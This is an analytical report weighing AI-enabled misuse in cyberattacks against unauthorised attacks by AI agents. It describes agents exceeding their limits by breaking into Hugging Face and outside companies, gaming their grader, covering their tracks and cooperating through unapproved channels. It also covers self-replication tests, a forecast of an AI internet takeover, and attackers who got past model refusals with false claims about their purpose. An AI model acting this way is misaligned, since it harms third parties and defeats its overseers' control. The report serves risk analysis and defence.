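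**Chasing a score** fits the Hugging Face case best. OpenAI describes the agents' behavior as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that the test's designers did not intend, and says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues disagree about what the agents were mainly after. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications closely and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

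The difference still matters because looking up answers defeats one test, while learning to fool a scorer would help an agent defeat any test scored the same way.

A desire for a high score can't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments whose results could help only other agents. The agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, usually agents with little time left, and sometimes pressured them. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which it taught models to work together through an official tool. The models later also cooperated through channels that nobody had approved.

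The main explanation for Anthropic's incidents is that Claude believed it was in a simulation, as it had been told in its instructions. An agent that attacks a company it thinks is imaginary has made a factual mistake. But that mistake excuses less of the behavior as evidence accumulates. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Mythos 5 rejected a correct conclusion for poor reasons.

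The explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident, where agents wrote that they were attacking outside infrastructure without permission. AISI says the evidence from its own incident is mixed, and it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent tried to cover its tracks, but a player in a realistic game might do the same.

**Poor configuration** contributed to every case. Claude would have harmed nobody if its internet connection had been closed, as its testers thought. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. It thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had specified which systems were out of bounds. By contrast, in the summary of its own incident, OpenAI describes the models' actions as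 "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Impossible tasks are another kind of bad configuration, and there is strong evidence that they matter. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But in some of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of bounds. Configuration determines whether an agent has the opportunity to do this and how strong the incentive is, but it can't explain why one model stops and another carries on when given the same opportunity.

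**Lasting dispositions** are the most worrying explanation and the hardest to test. The best evidence for them comes from OpenAI's review of its training records. In one example, a model had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that offered no way to set it. The model gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, as did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents. The research model had also been in training while agents had an unofficial message board and internet access, so it may have learned habits it later used in the ExploitGym test.

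Other evidence suggests that these tendencies depend heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' models normally run with, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. It describes the Hugging Face incident as an "outlier scenario", but one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

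More hopefully, Anthropic reports that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop after identifying its target as real. But this was one run of one model, and Anthropic says the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5 is less encouraging, because it went out of bounds in two sets of tests that different organisations ran with different instructions.

The most plausible explanation is that training rewarded models for persistence and for getting around obstacles, and that hard tasks with weak boundaries brought out those habits. To confirm this, researchers would have to run the same model many times while changing one condition at a time, such as whether the task has a solution or whether the instructions name the systems that are off limits. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI restricted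 access to it after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could only read the records it had left.

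## Which of the two risks is greater?

Judged by the harm done so far, misuse is by far the greater risk. People have used AI to steal millions of records, while the known unauthorised actions by AI systems have done their victims little harm. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents acting on its own might soon be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Even a small chance of such a loss could outweigh many ordinary thefts, so which risk is greater depends heavily on how likely such an attack is.

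### The record on seven measures

| Measure | Misuse | Unauthorised AI action |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 289 published reports since 2023, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November | 44 incidents on METR's list, with confirmed break-ins at only a handful of outside organisations |
| Harm so far | Millions of stolen records; access to ministries, arms companies and banks | Small data thefts, exposed credentials and the cost of cleaning up |
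| Largest plausible harm | Deliberate disruption of hospitals, power supplies or a widely used software supplier | The same disruption as a side effect, or the internet-wide takeover that Amodei fears |
| Who the victims are | Organisations with something worth stealing, and neglected systems | Whoever has something that seems useful for the agent's task |
| Time to detection | Very uneven: Google caught one exploit before its launch, but found exploit_agent only because its operator was careless | 3 days at AISI, 9 at OpenAI, about 3 months for Anthropic's earliest case |
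| Does punishment deter? | Some criminals, but probably few state hackers | Not the agents, though perhaps the companies that run them |
| Growth as models improve | Attacks become cheaper and need less skill | Agents become more numerous and better at breaking in, but training may make them less likely to stray |

The number of cases depends on what counts as a case. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. That is about 340 in a month, more than the *AI Hacking Incidents* database lists for misuse in almost four years. The Centre's count almost certainly includes many minor episodes, since so few break-ins are known. A single entry in the misuse database, however, can cover a campaign against hundreds of organisations, so a ratio of the two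 totals would be meaningless.

Harm is easier to compare, although published accounts mostly report the number of records and servers affected, not financial losses. In one South Korean case, the attackers took about 8.2 million records. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

The largest plausible harm may be similar for both risks. In 2024 a faulty software update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). A criminal using AI or an AI system acting on its own could cause similar disruption through one supplier. The two risks differ more in how likely each is to cause harm on that scale.

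Criminals look for the most valuable data, while an agent acting on its own looks for whatever helps it finish its task. Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a real company's data during its test and had no plan to sell them. But such an attack is harder to prepare for. A ministry or a bank can expect spies and thieves, while a company has no reason to expect an attack caused by sharing its name with a fictional target in someone else's test.

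The companies running the tests took days or months to detect unauthorised actions, even though the agents ran on the companies' own accounts and left a written record of their reasoning. Outsiders can take longer. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an investigation published on 11 September that attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, to OpenAI's agents, though RubyGems had not confirmed this. With misuse, nobody can be sure how long attacks usually go unnoticed, because criminals don't share their logs.

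Prison can deter a person, but a threat of shutdown would not have deterred the agents that volunteered for risky experiments at Hugging Face, because they usually had little time left. Any deterrent against attacks by AI agents has to work on the company that trains or runs them.

Both risks grow as AI gets better at hacking. Misuse is limited by the need for people, who still choose most of the targets and turn stolen data into money. Unauthorised action by AI also depends on how often agents go beyond what they were authorised to do, and on how many agents are running. Developers can change how often this happens by retraining a model, which affects every copy, but they have no comparable way to change how criminals behave. If retraining goes wrong, however, every copy has the same fault.

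### The case for putting misuse first

Writers seldom argue for this ranking outright, so the argument for it has to come mostly from the organisations that track attackers. Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report on malicious use, perhaps the closest thing the ranking has to a founding text, excluded accidents from its scope but did not claim that they mattered less.

Human attackers decide what damage they want to do, then plan how to do it. The espionage group GTG-20006 targeted ministries and makers of drone parts for the information it could get there. An AI agent that strays does harm as a by-product of some other task, and most of what it could damage is of no use to that task. There are also already many human attackers. Miessler found 26 groups using open-source hacking frameworks in real operations, counting only those that investigators had noticed.

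Human attackers also adapt when someone stops them. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that in a number of cases attackers blocked by Claude's safeguards moved to open-source models. A company that discovers its own agent misbehaving can usually switch it off, and the agent can't move to another model as a human attacker can.

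Any ability that would make a rogue swarm of AIs dangerous would also be useful to a person who wanted to cause the same damage. Researchers at Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could take over people's WeChat accounts, read their messages and pass itself on to their contacts without anyone clicking a link. A criminal could use a similar worm even if no AI ever disobeyed its instructions. On this argument, there are people who would order even the worst attack that an AI could carry out without authorisation, and they would be able to do so.

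The argument is strong on the present record but has two weaknesses. First, human attackers' aims limit the damage they do. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a government has to think about retaliation. Most of the published cases involve theft, spying or extortion, with very little destruction for its own sake. Second, some of the 289 attacks would have succeeded without AI, so AI caused only part of the total harm. By contrast, the break-in at Hugging Face would not have happened without the agents.

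Fraud cases inflate the count of misuse incidents, and concealed attacks reduce it. Neither reporting bias seems large enough to cancel the difference in recorded harm between misuse and autonomous attacks.

Two findings would count heavily against this position. One is an AI system in ordinary use launching an unauthorised attack that cost its victims as much as a major criminal campaign. The other is a good controlled trial showing that the newest models add little to what attackers can do with older ones. Insurance claims would also help to compare the two risks, because they would measure both kinds of harm in money, provided the insurers recorded whether a person or an AI system started each attack.

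### The case for putting unauthorised AI action first

The main argument that AI systems attacking on their own are the greater risk is that many copies of one model can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of joining an attack. If the agents decide independently, about ten will join, and the chance that more than 25 join is less than one in 10,000. If they share the same training and influence one another, then in the extreme case all 1,000 join 1% of the time and none joins otherwise. The average is ten in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the risk of an attack by the entire fleet.

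The Hugging Face break-in looked more like AI systems attacking on their own than malicious use. Nearly all the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. Criminal groups recruit members too, but the people they recruit do not normally all change their minds within hours.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people have already begun to lose control of AI and worries about the consequences. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026 he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Hindustan Times reported him as saying that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, then returned and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He said similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

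Russell's question gives a reason to worry about unauthorised action by AI even while its victims lose little. Police can arrest criminals and governments can bargain with one another, but both depend on people staying in control. His account of July is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's, in which the agents gained administrator control of only part of its research systems. OpenAI also regained control of those systems, although people noticed the loss late. The dispute is over whether people could reverse such a loss of control with a much more capable system.

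In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the July agents, which attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He argues that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have done catastrophic damage. Because AI is improving quickly, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked devices under the attacker's control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

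The window runs from about March to September 2027, so the forecast is still open. It is about what AI will be capable of, and Amodei gives no probability for the attack. He lists misuse among the serious risks of AI in the same essay, but the two developments that persuaded him to call for a slowdown were the July incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, neither of which is misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and says that the right choices can make the risks very small.

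His reasoning relies on a weak assumption that misalignment stays about the same while capability grows. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the tendency to attack depends heavily on the setting, and in AISI's simulations the newer of two models completed attacks more often. Neither result establishes what a more capable swarm would do.

Amodei also has a commercial interest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing when he wrote, and a warning about AI's power can also serve as advertising. Yet he was asking his own industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of his main competitor, OpenAI, agreed with him.

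### Could a swarm really hold the internet?

Most of the security experts who replied to Amodei objected to the word "entire". The internet consists of many networks, whose millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. Vishal Misra, a computing expert at Columbia University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that this diversity is a defence and that "there is no central switch to flip". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that a takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

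On 19 March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four criminal botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices in hundreds of thousands of attacks. Ten years earlier, the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and passed 600,000 at its peak, according to 凤凰网. Even three million is a fraction of one per cent of the billions of devices online. An AI swarm would have to infect far more devices than these botnets did to control the internet, though it could do a great deal of damage with fewer.

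The experts' other main objection is computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked devices do simple jobs, but an AI swarm also has to run a model somewhere. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that the provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, while anyone using an open model has to pay for the computers. He calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, adds that agents would need human help to get much more computing power.

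Cost may limit AI agents less than Lee suggests. Attackers already run AI models on stolen access keys. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation, an early sign of agents seeking resources. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes an agent that arranges to run on another company's hardware, where its developer cannot turn it off and the people paying may not know it is there. None of this shows that a swarm could support itself for long, but theft and deception are possible ways around the cost.

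In October Anthropic published experiments on the missing step, in which a model copies itself to new machines. It found that medium-sized and smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), could already perform many of the separate tasks involved but seldom completed the whole process reliably. The models did spread across a simplified test network, and Anthropic suggested that a swarm of them could combine computing power from cheap household devices. It said small models could be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

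In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that running a small model on cheap TVs is no security crisis, and detects "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found the results worrying even though they came from controlled conditions, because a worm that can improvise might leave defenders with no single place to shut it down. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the post describes a possibility whose likelihood nobody yet knows. Her reading seems the fairest, because an experiment on a simplified network rebuts the claim that models are too big to move around but provides little evidence about networks whose owners fight back.

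A more limited version of the forecast is still plausible. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an incident "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". He expects trouble from agents that miss what people leave unsaid, such as one that breaks into websites because somebody told it to collect data. He worries most about an industrial accident. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel thinks agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers.

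The evidence on unauthorised action has its own reporting bias. Most known cases come from tests, where developers keep full records and can search them afterwards. An agent that acted without authorisation inside an ordinary company might leave no record that anyone would think to read. Intrusions by AI systems acting on their own can also be mistaken for malicious use. For five days in July the public knew only that an unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and most observers would reasonably have assumed a criminal was behind it.

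Fear can lead people to overestimate the risk of AI systems attacking on their own. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator suffered disruptions in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies found no evidence of malicious AI activity. A router installation caused the regulator's disruption, and a software bug caused JPMorgan's.

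Amodei's forecast would become much more credible if agents kept running after their developer had cut off their access, or if a model spread through a realistic network with active defenders. It would become less credible if capable models repeatedly stayed within bounds in tests that gave them impossible tasks and an open connection. Reaching September 2027 without a catastrophe would weaken it only a little, because he was also asking companies to prevent one, and tighter controls might be the reason it didn't happen.

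### The case that both are ordinary security failures

Many security specialists think that asking which risk is greater misses the point. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence. Hürriyet Daily News also quotes Misra as saying that the agents did what their training rewarded and that no security engineer would have allowed such a lax test environment to run.

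The Forescout manager writing in TechRadar gives the fullest version of the argument. He compares the incidents to old problems, such as a firewall rule that blocks one route while an overlooked connection leaves another open. He argues that instructions to an AI system cannot make up for weak infrastructure. He recommends an approach called "Assume Autonomy", in which a defender expects that attackers and the defender's own tools may both act without human direction. In either case, the defender limits what each identity can reach, monitors what it does, and is able to stop it and undo the damage. Forescout sells security products, so the recommendation suits its business, but that is not a reason for defenders to ignore it.

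Recorded incidents support much of this. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and the same action would have been right against a criminal. Stolen or exposed credentials played a part in both kinds of attack. In a fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. This sounds at least partly like a fault in the set-up around the model.

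Some also argue that the cause makes no difference to policy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay about Amodei's proposal, Alberto argues that the danger is real and the case for caution stands whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from industry-wide negligence.

The distinction matters a great deal for preventing future attacks, though it matters little to an organisation while it is under attack. Banning an account does nothing about an agent that its own developer launched, and training a company's agents better will not stop a criminal who has downloaded a different model. Negligence also cannot explain why models behaved differently under similar conditions. In AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 strayed in about a fifth of its runs, while five of the other six models never did. All seven had the same open connection, although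 the agents did not always start from a fresh state.

Controlled experiments could settle some of this disagreement by giving agents clear boundaries and solvable tasks. If the agents then stopped trying to break in, poor set-up would explain most of the problem. If they kept trying but failed, the security controls would be working, but the agents would still be disposed to attack, which would become more worrying as their hacking skills improved.

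### How official reviews treat the two

None of the major reviews of AI risk clearly ranks one above the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, sorts risks into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights the report's growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are mainly misuse problems. The report came out in February, months before the Hugging Face break-in, so that emphasis reflects the evidence available then.

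The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, also before the break-in. Its summary treats criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks as a documented present harm. Among possible catastrophes, it lists both malicious use by novices and the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It also notes that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

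After July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted a separate brief to loss of control, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief interprets the Hugging Face incident in two ways. The immediate lesson, which matches the security specialists' view, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief ranks these two explanations of one incident but doesn't establish how either compares with criminal use of AI.

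*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The panel does not take this uncertainty as a sign of safety.

AI developers divide the subject differently. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which GPT-6 Astra reached, describes what a model can do without human help, so it covers both attacks by criminals using the model and attacks by the model itself. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ, and present both as risks of severe harm. Amodei's January essay discussed the risk of AI going rogue before misuse, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That order may reflect what he worries about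 most, or only how he chose to arrange the essay.

### Frequent small losses against one very large one

Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added together. It allows weekly thefts to be compared with a disaster that may never occur. The figures below are invented, except for the size of the very large loss, which is loosely based on Amodei's "hundreds of billions".

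| Illustrative figures for one year | Misuse | Unauthorised AI action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ordinary cases | 200 | 20 |
| Average loss per case | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected loss from ordinary cases | $1 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Size of one very large event | none assumed | $200 billion |
| Chance of that event | none assumed | *p* |
| Total expected loss | $1 billion | $0.01 billion + *p* × $200 billion |

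The two totals are equal when *p*, the yearly chance of the disaster, is 0.99 / 200, or about 0.5%. Below that, misuse is the greater risk, and above it, unauthorised action is. At 0.1%, the expected loss from unauthorised action is $0.21 billion, about a fifth of the loss from misuse. At 1%, it is $2.01 billion, about twice the loss from misuse.

The table leaves out the possibility that a person might use AI to cause an equally large disaster on purpose. Let *q* be the yearly chance of that, *M* and *U* the ordinary losses from misuse and unauthorised action, and *D* the size of the disaster. The ranking then flips when *p* exceeds

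*q* + (*M* − *U*) / *D*

Changing one assumption at a time moves the flipping point a long way:

| Change to the illustrative figures | Ranking flips when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.5% |
| The very large event costs $20 billion | 5% |
| Ordinary misuse costs $10 billion a year | 5% |
| Only a quarter of the misuse losses are due to AI | 0.12% |
| People have a 1% chance of causing an equally large event with AI | 1.5% |

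The last row contains the best argument for putting misuse first. If a criminal or a government could start the same botnet deliberately, unauthorised action by AI is the greater risk only if it is more likely than a deliberate launch, and by enough to outweigh the ordinary thefts as well. The row above it weakens the case for putting misuse first, since thefts that would have happened anyway should not count against AI.

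Whether 0.5% is high or low depends on several judgments. If there is a 20% chance that a swarm becomes capable of such damage within the year, a 10% chance that a capable swarm then strays with an opportunity to do it, and a 25% chance that nobody stops it in time, the combined chance is 0.5%, exactly the point at which the ranking flips. A sceptic who put the three at 2%, 5% and 10% would get 0.01% and rank misuse as by far the greater risk. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and reasonable people could hold either.

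Some researchers think the stakes are much larger. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year, for a loss far beyond $200 billion. The table matters little to anyone who accepts his estimate. But he was talking about superintelligence in general, and his estimate does not show how much of the danger would come through cyberattacks, or how much from AI acting without a human instigator.

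Waiting to see whether a disaster happens will not quickly show which risk is greater, because a year without one would be 99.99% likely if the yearly chance were 0.01%, and still 95% likely if it were 5%. The evidence has to come from the separate steps that could lead to a disaster: whether agents can spread and keep running against real defenders, how often they stray from their instructions under ordinary conditions, and how fast their operators notice. Researchers can test the first two, and the July incidents provided early, discouraging evidence on the third.

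## What do usage policies, refusals and account bans prevent?

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers of all skill levels who left their AI logs behind relied mainly on closed commercial models, which people can use but not download. The provider of a closed model handles every request on its own computers, so it can try to stop attacks in ways that nobody can with an open-weight model. It can set rules, train the model to refuse, screen requests with classifiers, watch accounts over time, and ban the people it catches.

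### What each layer has to go on

A usage policy is a set of terms that gives the provider grounds to act against users who break them, but it does not block anything by itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". It also forbids creating malware and launching denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. It allows security research on the user's own systems, on other systems with the owner's permission, and within bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit or end their access.

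Anthropic added the section on hacking to its usage policy in September 2025, after its first report on misuse showed the potential for malware and large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* are shorter and prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Under OpenAI's terms, even vetted government agencies may not use its models for offensive operations.

The other layers enforce these rules, each with different information.

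| Layer | What it has to go on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing, since it is only a written rule | Give the provider grounds to act |
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far | Make the model decline a request |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers as they pass through | Block one before it takes effect |
| Account monitoring | What an account does over days or weeks | Reveal a pattern that no single request shows |
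| Bans | Whatever the other layers found | Cut off an account or an organisation |

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, but it responds to each request in the context of the conversation rather than by checking a fixed list. What the user says about the purpose of the work can therefore change its answer.

A classifier is a separate model with a narrower job. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, describes two categories of activity that the company's classifiers block by default. "Prohibited use" covers work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. "High risk dual use" covers work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Defenders can apply for permission to do dual-use work.

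Monitoring over time requires records. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic keeps none of their data, which presumably leaves investigators little to review. Anthropic normally requires people with adjusted cyber safeguards to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A security tester hired by a bank and a thief targeting the same bank may both ask a model, word for word, to check whether a server has a known flaw and show that the flaw can be exploited. The difference is the tester's contract with the bank, which the model cannot inspect.

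OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* makes the same point about red teams, the groups that organisations hire to attack them. The malware researchers write that in many cases the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware incident "is who pays for the report", and they doubt that even people can reliably tell the two apart.

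A safeguard that reads only text cannot distinguish a thief from a security tester who sends the same requests. If a classifier blocks 90% of the thief's requests, it also blocks 90% of the tester's. Making it more accurate doesn't help, because the text contains nothing that separates the two users. Only outside information can do that, such as proof of who they are, evidence that the target's owner agreed, or a record of what else the account has done. Vetting users supplies some of this information, although OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

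Some steps of an attack require the attacker to reveal its purpose. For example, hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask how much ransom a company would pay for its stolen files. Refusals should work best at these steps, which often come late in the attack.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, found an example in AI logs it collected from attackers' machines. One person, who knew little about programming, asked a model for software to test how well a home network coped with a flood of traffic, and the model built it. Later in the conversation, the person mentioned Android televisions and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them already. The model then objected repeatedly but, as Cisco Talos points out, it had already delivered the basic tool. The objections still hindered the operator, who had to argue with the model over every repair to the software.

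Models also miss contradictions in the conversation. Another person in the Talos logs wanted to send emails to tens of millions of addresses under the name of an old social website. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. The person then claimed that they had signed up, and the model accepted this, although the dataset names showed that the addresses came from other companies. It even invented an explanation for those names. The model already had evidence of the deception, so the missing contract was not the problem in this case.

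### An amateur and fourteen companies

In 2026 a friend of the OALABS researchers discovered that an intruder had broken into one of their servers and was launching attacks from it. Before cleaning the machine, the friend downloaded the intruder's working directory, which held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because the intruder had installed both agents on the server, the logs included his prompts and the agents' actions and written reasoning. They recorded break-ins at at least 14 companies.

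The man was an amateur, and SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes his instructions as vague and full of typos. He had also used the same copy of Claude to tidy up his CV, which gave the researchers his real name and education.

Across those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The agents otherwise mapped the targets' exposed services, looked up known flaws, wrote exploits and copied out data. Claude then drafted a report on each victim, with an estimate of the stolen data's value.

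According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most of the refusals came when the attacker asked how to make money from the data. The agents often correctly recognised that a security test would not include this step. He got past these refusals too by misrepresenting what the work was for, and Claude eventually ranked his victims by likely ransom in a document titled "Goldmine".

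Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms he sold anything or was paid. One of the machines he entered was attached to a bitcoin wallet holding about $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted. That ordinary security measure protected the money after all of the AI companies' safeguards had failed to stop him.

Ten refusals in more than 1,000 sessions is less than one per 100 sessions. This is not the rate at which the models refused malicious requests, because a session can contain many requests and some of his sessions were probably ordinary programming work. Ten is still a strikingly low number of refusals for a record that includes at least 14 break-ins.

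The OALABS researchers ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a program for sorting the recovered sessions. A provider that investigated everyone with a handful of violations would therefore have flagged the researchers along with the criminal. Under Anthropic's own policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

### The Aur0ra gang

The second set of logs comes from Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that began claiming victims in 2026. The gang used Cursor, a coding assistant now owned by SpaceX, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the logs on a server that the gang had accidentally left open to the internet.

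A Reuters investigation published by Business Standard describes 28 chat sessions between 8 April and 21 May. Reuters reviewed part of the data and identified six of the at least seven companies the gang broke into. They included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing sites.

The agent refused a handful of requests that it considered harmful or illegal. Gambit says that the gang almost always overcame these refusals, again with a false account of the work. The agent then carried out hundreds of malicious operations, including the theft of credentials. In one log, it reasoned, "This is a test environment, so it is legal." The rule it applied was roughly right, but it was not in a test environment, and nothing in the conversation allowed it to check.

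The agent's contribution is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the gang started using it after the initial compromise and gave it credentials or an existing route into the network. Most of its commands failed at the first attempt. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimates from the logs that it "probably" made the attackers 30% to 50% faster, but he had no comparison group. Reuters could not establish how much the break-ins depended on the agent's help. On this evidence, the agent's mistakes hindered the gang at least as much as its refusals did.

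Counts of the victims differ by source. OODA Loop explains that Gambit counted ten organisations whose networks the agent worked in, while Reuters counted confirmed breaches. According to UltraViolet Cyber, the security company CloudSEK separately found activity against more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July, and the attackers gained control across the network at 17 of them. CloudSEK's figure covers all the gang's operations, and nobody has established how many involved an AI agent.

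Researchers could study both cases because the attackers were careless with their logs and succeeded in breaking in. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left no victims and probably no logs worth publishing, so the cases are poor evidence of how many people refusals stop. They do show that a refusal doesn't reliably stop someone who keeps asking, even someone with little skill.

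### How well do classifiers work?

No known study measures how often the providers' cyber classifiers miss an attack or block legitimate work. The two cases are weak evidence about the current classifiers. OALABS notes that the attacker in its case used models at least a generation behind the best, and Anthropic was still introducing new cyber protections in April 2026, when the Aur0ra sessions began.

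Anthropic's September report on misuse offers some indirect evidence that stronger safeguards help. Anthropic says that none of the malicious cyber operations in the report used its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, and it points to the safeguards on Mythos as a reason. But limits on who could use Mythos may explain part of this, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models were capable enough for the attackers it caught.

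The independent evidence is less favourable. Cisco Talos found that most attackers in its logs got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, whichever company's model they used. Talos collected logs only from people who had already used AI for something suspicious, so this finding has the same bias as the two cases.

Legitimate users have documented the opposite error in more detail. In April 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers that Claude Code had suddenly begun to block their work on exploits. If the system had flagged something earlier in the conversation as a violation, it could reject even a harmless follow-up message, and the researcher had to start again.

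In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes hitting such a block and applying for an exemption, which Anthropic granted a few days later. Some people who used Claude through Cursor, the product the Aur0ra gang was also using, could not apply this way. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Anthropic told them to ask Cursor about an exemption, and that Cursor replied it was still working on one and would offer it to large customers first.

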